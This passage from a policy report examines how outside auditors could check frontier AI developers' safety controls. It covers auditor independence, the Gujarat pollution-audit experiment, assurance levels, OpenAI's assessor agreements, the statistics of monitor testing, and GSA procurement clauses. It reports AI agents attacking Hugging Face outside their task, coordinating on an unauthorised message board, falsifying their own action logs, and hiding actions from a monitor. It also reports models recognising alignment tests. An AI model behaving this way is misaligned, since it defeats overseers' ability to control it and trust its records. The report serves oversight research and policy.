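Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors will have relationships with developers and focus on managing them. They want cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between auditor and client in either direction, and mandatory disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A workable rule could bar an auditor from designing controls it will assess, and require it to publish all income,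 credits and joint projects from the previous two years so that readers can decide how much to discount its reports.

### Who may dismiss it

A developer rarely needs to dismiss an evaluator, because engagements are short. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo Research's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment for early 2027 but haven't finalised the details, so Transluce will write its first report before the terms of its next engagement are settled.

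If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also take concerns directly to the committee. This is better than having no appeal, provided the committee is independent of management. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' campaign page, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. That overlap doesn't show how the committee has handled a dispute.

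Companies listed in the United States follow stricter rules for their financial auditors. A committee of the board, rather than management, appoints and dismisses the auditor. When an auditor leaves, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then states whether it agrees with the company's account. The six signatories could adopt similar rules without a new law. Their board committees could appoint auditors for three-year terms and publish the reasons if a term ends early.

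Secrecy clauses would also have to change. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 make the terms of the agreement confidential, which would make it hard for a departing assessor to explain what went wrong. Apollo Research and Transluce have since secured the right to publicly describe the conditions they work under.

A company can also dismiss the people an auditor relies on. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated grounds involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to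 help an auditor.

### Who checks its work

Nobody routinely repeats an AI auditor's work. Transluce will report the conditions of its pilot against a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers will be able to see how much freedom its staff had, but not whether a second team with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

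Much of this debate relies on analogy and common sense, but there is one good experiment, and it comes from Indian factories.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to be certified by the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

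The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurement. Soon after the auditor's visit, independent engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

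In the comparison group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that is hard to explain by faulty instruments.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This average effect was modest, but the reductions came mainly from the worst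 polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't tell us how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone.

### What carries over to six developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The six signatories could pay into a fund that someone else manages and uses to pay the auditors. The fund would have to cover model use and computing as well as salaries, or the auditors would still depend on credits from the companies. The signatories could easily afford this, judging by what Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to invest.

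Back-checks work wherever a second person can repeat the measurement. Under the model clause with 300 attempts to make an AI model break into a decoy system, a second team could re-examine a random 60 of the 300 logs. If the auditor had concealed ten failures, the team would find at least one of them about 90% of the time. If the auditor had concealed only one, the team would find it 20% of the time. At those odds, an auditor benefits from lying on average unless the loss from being caught is more than four times the gain. Loss of accreditation might well be that serious, but a quiet reprimand would not. No such check is possible when an auditor reports only that controls are "operating as intended", because a second team could disagree without either having misreported anything. Back-checks also expose a company's secrets to more outsiders, so developers will resist them.

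Random assignment is much harder with so few organisations. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose six evaluators are qualified to examine a developer, but four have had joint projects with it or received credits from it in the past year. A strict conflict rule would exclude those four. If the developer objected to one of the other two on security grounds, only one would remain and the choice would no longer be random. Even without objections, each developer would meet the same few evaluators again every few years, and both sides would remember the last report. Assigning individual staff at random, or requiring a change of evaluator every three years, would be easier but would achieve less.

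The legal setting also differs. Gujarat's plants had to undergo an audit and couldn't refuse their assigned auditor, and the regulator could shut down a serious offender. A signatory of the Accord can refuse an assigned auditor and remain in business. The drop in pollution probably depended on the regulator's power, so we shouldn't expect better reports alone to make AI developers behave better.

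The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke, and their main problem was honesty. Frontier AI auditors also lack good methods, so even an auditor with perfect incentives can pass a dangerous system. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, admitted afterwards that investigators lack good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

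### Rules for the auditors

The most vocal objection to the Accord's third layer comes from professional auditors. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, complains that the text doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN calls for rules for auditors too. The commentary argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

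Both firms sell assurance, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman provides the services it discusses. Their factual claim is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading one page of text. Their commercial interest matters more for the remedy. Desai wants minimum qualifications, conflict disclosures, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which a recognised body certifies that an auditor is competent and impartial. If the qualifications follow the traditions of accounting and information security, Schellman will meet them immediately, while a nonprofit staffed by machine learning researchers may not. The technical evaluators have interests of their own. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes tiered accreditation with specialty endorsements. That would at least let each kind of auditor qualify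 for the work it can do.

California lawmakers have been working on bills to regulate auditors and verification bodies. They have amended both bills since 2025, so the details here describe the original designs and may differ from the current text. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits the bill covers, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Buyers could use the register to identify an auditor, but it is weaker than a licence because enrolling doesn't prove that an auditor can detect a dangerous model.

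SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state designate private bodies to verify AI developers' safety. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would approve each body for three years, based on its plan for assessing risk and staying independent of the industry, and could revoke the approval. A developer sued over injury or damage could use a body's certification of its model as a defence. This would give companies a reason to seek verification even though no law required it.

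The main risk of that design comes from the same feature that makes it attractive. If a certificate from any approved body gives the same protection in court, developers will prefer the body that is easiest to satisfy, and the bodies will know this. Official approval does not prevent this by itself. The auditors in Gujarat were already certified by the regulator when they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

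## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

An auditor starts from a claim the company makes about itself, such as "Every internal use of our strongest model is monitored." Internal use matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company's own tools may have broader permissions than its public product. Checking this claim could take an auditor months.

### From one sentence to a list of claims

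The auditor begins by splitting the sentence into parts that could each be false. "Every" implies that the company knows all the ways its staff and software reach the model. "Internal use" might mean only staff typing questions, or also coding agents, training runs and safety tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, so a definition that left out tests would have missed them. "Our strongest model" could be the newest release or an unreleased one. "Monitored" could mean that a person investigates suspicious behaviour, or only that a computer stores a log that nobody reads.

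Next the auditor fixes the criteria. For "monitored", the criteria might require an automated monitor to read every action within ten minutes and a person to look at each serious alert within a day. These figures are invented, because the field has no agreed criteria detailed enough to use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to register their tests and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise, an auditor who already knows that the monitor takes 40 minutes could easily decide that an hour is reasonable.

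### Agreeing the scope

The scope sets which systems, teams and dates the auditor will examine. An audit can be right about everything in its scope and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe several versions, any of which could affect the monitoring claim. The auditor might examine the company's well-monitored coding tool while a research team uses the same model through an unmonitored script. An engineer might replace the monitor with a cheaper one a week after the audit. Several agents might split a forbidden task so that each agent's session looks harmless. Even if the monitoring is excellent, poor security might let a thief copy the model's weights and run it elsewhere with no monitoring.

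For these reasons, the paper recommends auditing the company as a whole and letting auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Companies would rather agree on a narrow scope in advance, partly because of valid concerns about cost and secrecy.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows what can happen when the audited party decides what is in scope. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices from 13.

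The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, requiring that the tool's output be the sole criterion, outweigh every other criterion or overrule a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. So an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. The study's title comes from the researchers' term for this situation.

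Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, and a figure below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion could explain the good results. An employer with a bad result has an incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool and leave the audit unpublished.

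A developer that is allowed to define "internal use" for itself has the same freedom. A simple safeguard is to require the company to list every use it wants to exclude, with a reason, and to print that list in the public report. Readers could then at least tell a system that passed from one that nobody examined.

### Access and the four assurance levels

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets it see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access extends to the model's weights and inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access, time and trust. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

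| Level | Access | Duration | Assumption about deception | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box use of several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | Months at least | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | $1 million or more |
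| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The company may conceal things, but the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Continuous | The company may cheat with great skill and resources | Several million dollars a year |

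For the monitoring claim, an AAL-1 auditor would ask the company for a list of internal uses and test the monitor on one of them. An AAL-2 auditor would pick its own sample of logs and interview engineers who might know of uses missing from the list. An AAL-3 auditor could see the company's computing activity at all times and look for work that no monitor had recorded. An AAL-4 auditor would also check the hardware, in case the company had forged its records.

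In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, and conceded that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They were much less certain about when AAL-3 (possibly early 2027) and AAL-4 (possibly late 2027) would become feasible.

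According to the paper, even an AAL-2 audit cannot detect "shadow" systems that a company has not disclosed. Verifying the word "every" in the running example therefore requires at least AAL-3, which the paper described as very difficult at the time. An AAL-2 auditor could honestly say only that the company monitors the uses that it listed and that the auditor sampled.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see

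OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors show more recent practice. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo Research's terms as thezvi quotes them, and on the restrictions that Mother Jones reports. The last column is this report's own comparison with the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Assessor | What it may see and do | Limits | Closest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
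| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour; its own tests | OpenAI chooses the staff it talks to and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | AAL-2 on one topic |
| METR | Checkpoints, records of model behaviour and monitoring records from one training run; sets its own priorities within it | One run only, narrower than METR's own proposal | AAL-2 in depth for that run, with no view of the company |
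| Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks; only material and researchers that OpenAI has approved; no public results on internal-only models | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | None, because it does not set out to verify a claim |

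(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.)

Goodfire may well see more of a model's internals than the other three, but this access gives readers no assurance unless Goodfire uses it to check something OpenAI has said. Apollo Research has the task closest to an audit, because it will assess four specific claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It can assess that claim only for the use that the records cover. If a team at OpenAI used a model without monitoring, Apollo Research would have no flagged behaviour from that team to study, and might never learn that the team existed.

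OpenAI says that assessors will have some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code and technical documentation, according to ITPro. Both thezvi and Mother Jones rightly say that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. thezvi notes, for example, that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages. Still, the agreements with Apollo Research and METR are a real advance in depth, though not in breadth, over what Brundage and colleagues saw in January. Transluce may go further in its planned second assessment, which would cover how test results influence release decisions.

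### Collecting evidence and testing the control

Once access is settled, the auditor looks for sets of company records that are unlikely to contain the same errors. Suppose the monitor recorded 9.4 million sessions with the model last quarter, while the company's computing records show 9.7 million. The 300,000 missing sessions might be duplicates or logging errors, or they might come from a team that can use the model without going through the monitor. Even a perfect match would not prove the records complete, because the company produced both sets. But if different departments keep them, an unlisted use would go unnoticed only if it were missing from both. Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for computing use is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to rely on the company's figures without verifying them.

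Records show that the monitor was running, but to test whether it works, the auditor stages actions that it ought to catch. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 in a pilot that closely matches the running example. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff.

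The two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. Comparing session counts would probably not have revealed the monitoring flaw, because a session can appear in the log even when some of its actions do not.

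### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the auditor stages 300 actions that should raise an alarm, and the monitor catches all of them. As with the 300 break-in attempts in the model clause, a control that fails in a small proportion *p* of cases can still pass. The same formula, turned round, gives the auditor a limit on *p*. For *n* independent trials, the auditor looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

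(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor runs 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so the auditor can write "below 1%". To write "below 0.1%", the auditor needs 3,000 trials without a failure. The real rate may be far lower than the bound, but the trials can't show that.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times. If the monitor always reacts the same way to the same scenario, the auditor has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Usually the monitor's reactions to a repeated scenario will be similar but not identical. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten repeats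 and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 5.5%.

Some trials may not test the monitor, because the model refuses to attempt the staged action or a missing file makes it impossible. A careless auditor would count both as successes for the monitor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals and broken tasks among the hazards that evaluators should always check for. In ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, the creators estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks can't be solved in the intended way. If 35% of the auditor's 300 trials were void, 195 would remain, and the bound would rise to about 1.5%.

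The bound also applies only to the version the auditor tested. METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The token budget used in a test can matter as much as the version. The playbook cites a British government test of hacking ability in which performance improved by up to 59% when the model could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and was still improving at 100 million. A monitor that catches an agent on a small token budget might not catch the same agent when it has ten times as many tokens to find a way round the monitor. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report the exact model, tools, safeguards and token budget.

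The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. The same playbook describes an experiment by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, compared with 0% of samples without that set-up. If a model suspected a test in 52% of an auditor's 300 trials, and behaved well whenever it did, only the other 144 trials would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would be about 2%. If it recognised all 300 as tests, the auditor would have no bound.

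For this reason the UK AI Security Institute studies whether models recognise tests as well as how they behave in them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, and analysed whether they could tell a test from real use.

An auditor checking the monitoring claim can partly avoid this difficulty by telling the model to evade the monitor. It then doesn't matter that the model knows it is being tested, as long as it tries its best. This tests how well the monitor works, but doesn't show how often a model would try to evade it unprompted.

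### Forming a conclusion

The conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence behind it. With the invented figures used so far, and assuming 300 valid and different scenarios, an auditor might write:

> The monitor recorded 97% of the sessions in the company's computing records. We could not establish what the other 3% were. The monitor caught all 300 actions we staged, which supports a failure rate below 1% for actions of this kind. We did not search for uses missing from both sets of records. We therefore cannot confirm that every internal use is monitored.

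If the company could explain the 3% but refused without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 shows how much a short engagement can establish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the work of two METR staff members and one Redwood Research scientist. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents had done and why, rather than auditing a claim against criteria.

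The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for analysis. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run that model either.

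This was enough for some firm findings. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. To check that they had most of the evidence, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period. (By the 3/*n* rule, even 100 successes out of 100 would only support "more than 97%".)

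The extra visits mattered a great deal. OpenAI had planned for two days, and in that time the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Wijk and colleagues admit that they initially mistook a recurring word on the board for the name of a project phase. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of a very important agent.

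The agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. The investigators found only small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler ones. This is a serious problem for anyone auditing the monitoring claim, because a company can monitor an agent's every session and still be relying on records the agent has falsified.

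There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

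The agreed scope excluded several of the questions a government buyer would care about most, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. The six-day investigation gave a good account of what happened in one week of July, but it did not establish whether OpenAI had its models under control. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

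### Who reads the report and who may redact it

Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The report should state the audit's scope, everything excluded from it, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor keeps the company's objections on file. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes only to a committee of the board.

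Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, because a full description of how to get past a monitor would help future attackers, and possibly future models if it ended up in their training data. But the company usually decides what is confidential. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and confidential information included whatever they had discovered by using an unreleased model.

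The terms have varied since then. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They could still state at the top that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Such a statement lets readers know whether the gaps matter without revealing anything the company wants to keep secret.

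The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring had weaker rights. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that the researchers could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

thezvi shows that Apollo Research has since obtained better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A more unusual rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that her team's scripts bypass the monitor, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so. The rule guards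 against publishing hearsay, but a chance remark is also one of the most likely ways to discover an unrecorded use.

An evaluator may hold back even when the company redacts nothing. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators are this open about the pressure, which is a good reason to settle publication rights before the work starts. A workable rule would let the company remove technical details but never the conclusion, the assurance level or the list of exclusions, and would require that CAISI receive an unredacted copy.

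### Checking the remediation

OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said in October that they had not verified this. The Hugging Face investigation also excluded OpenAI's repairs, so neither of the summer's engagements established whether OpenAI had fixed anything.

An auditor who checks a repair has to do more than repeat the trial that failed, because the company may have blocked only that trial. The auditor needs new trials that exploit the same weakness in other ways. If the monitor missed one action in 300, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.6%. After the company fixes that fault, the auditor can't report the other 299 trials as a clean run, even if the company asks, because they tested the old monitor. To report a miss rate "below 1%" for the repaired monitor, the auditor needs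 about 300 new trials without a miss.

Later changes can undo a repair too. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change. For the monitoring claim, obvious candidates are a new model, a new monitor or a new way for staff to reach the model, and a frontier developer could easily introduce one of these before the auditor finishes the report.

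## Writing the condition into a public contract

An audit report affects a sale only if the contract attaches consequences to it. An official who wants an outside auditor to check a developer's safety controls must decide where in the purchase to put that requirement. The choice determines who checks compliance and how soon a failure affects the developer.

### Where a requirement can go

The examples below all concern an independent audit of the developer. A flow-down is a contract term that obliges the main supplier to impose a requirement on its subcontractors.

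| Place | Example | Who checks | When it bites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Only suppliers whose developer has a recent audit may bid | The contracting officer, from a document | Before anyone reads the bid |
| Attestation | The supplier signs a statement that the developer passed | Often nobody, unless someone complains | When someone shows that the statement was false |
| Scoring | A good audit earns up to 10 points out of 100 | The panel that compares bids | At the award, if the contest is close |
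| Performance term | The developer keeps its monitoring running throughout the contract | The official who manages the contract | At any time during the contract |
| Right to inspect | The agency may send in its own tester | The agency | When the agency uses the right |
| Incident notice | The supplier reports a failed control within 72 hours | The supplier itself | After a failure that the supplier knows about |
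| Flow-down | A reseller must bind the developer to the same terms | The reseller | When the reseller signs or enforces its own contract |
| Suspension | The agency stops using the model until the developer repairs a fault | The agency | Immediately |
| Termination | The agency ends the contract | The contracting officer, and a court or board if the supplier objects | Usually after notice and a chance to correct the fault |

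An eligibility rule is easy to administer, and a bidder that fails it loses the whole sale. But the rule only covers what the bidder did before the award. A developer could present a good report in January, win the contract in March and switch off its monitoring in April. To catch that, the agency needs a performance term and someone with the skill and access to inspect. Khan's point about the government's shortage of such people applies here too.

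Awarding points for an audit when scoring bids is less strict than requiring one. If an audit is worth 10 points, a developer without one can still win by offering a price that earns 12 more points than an audited rival's. Scoring is therefore a poor way to set a minimum standard. It makes more sense while only one or two developers could pass an audit, because an eligibility rule would then leave the agency with hardly any bids.

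Suspension is a more believable threat than termination because it is easier to reverse. Termination looks like the strongest sanction, but the agency also loses a working system.

### The GSA clause

GSA clause 552.239-7001, issued on 28 September 2026 and effective from 19 October, uses most of these places. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

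Many suppliers sell through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026), written about an earlier draft, says that suppliers have 60 days to accept such a change and that GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that refuse.

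The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a large language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It covers a chatbot that a benefits agency buys to draft letters, but not one that a contractor uses for its own invoices. It probably does not cover a mapping product with a small AI search box.

When the clause applies, it imposes these main duties:

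- **Data.** The contractor may not train or improve models with government data unless the contract expressly allows it. It also may not use the data for advertising or sell it, as ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports. It must generally keep the data on agreed premises or in services authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud computing, and delete it when the contract ends.
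- **Notices.** The 72-hour deadline for reporting known violations also applies to incidents affecting the model that may put government data at risk, and the contractor must then send daily updates. Legal 500 adds that it must give 30 days' notice before a material change such as replacing the model.
- **Oversight.** The model must give the government "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system works through several steps, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded. MeriTalk notes that this does not extend to explaining the model's internal reasoning.
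- **Testing.** The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
- **Suspension.** The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- **Flow-down.** The contractor must pass the requirements to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, to the extent that they handle government data.

If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. That cap would be 25 cents on a $1 order, and Laura Stanton of GSA said that agencies could get frontier models for $1 or less, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

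### What changed between March and September

GSA first showed the draft to industry on 6 March and gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to 3 April. One lawyer told FedScoop that she had never seen anything as substantive go through a Schedule modification (*GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*). GSA released a second draft on 17 June.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the full March text. For the June draft, the table relies mainly on Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). For the final version, it uses FedScoop and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

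| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language models that are a material feature and directly handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Prefer US systems | Prefer US systems, with exceptions for some open models |
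| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed mandatory duties | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
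| Cost of removing the system | Contractor liable, without a cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Suppliers objected most strongly to being held responsible for developers they could not control. Under the March draft, a small integrator that used a model through a commercial interface would have been responsible for the developer's conduct, even if it had no practical way to influence the developer. The software industry group BSA argued that most companies supplying language models as a service probably could not comply with the June draft. PSC (2026), the comments of a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and asked GSA to phase in the clause.

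Both objections have merit. A contractor can't report a model change that the developer hasn't disclosed to it, and a developer that publishes its weights may never learn who is reselling them. GSA accepted only part of the argument. The final clause calls for "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors but keeps the main contractor responsible for compliance.

Suppliers also objected that the clause overrides their standard terms. Those terms often include the developer's rules on dangerous uses, so a purchasing condition can weaken a developer's safeguards as well as strengthen them. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies, and Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that remained in June. The March draft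 also required a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", the issue at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Whether the clause reaches the developer's own safety practices

If the clause had been in OpenAI's government contracts in July, it would probably have had very little effect on the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. OpenAI would have had to send an incident notice only if the attack put government data at risk. The flow-down terms would not have helped either, because they apply only where government data is involved, and the test had no known connection to any.

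Three terms come closer. Contractors must make reasonable efforts in how they "design, train, and configure" a model, but the purpose of this term is to make its answers accurate. The government may test a model for safety, which could reveal that it helps with cyber-attacks, but not that the developer skipped a test before release. The closest term is a duty to report, within seven days, any material change that materially reduces the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. This duty applies when the developer weakens a guardrail, but not when the guardrail was inadequate from the start.

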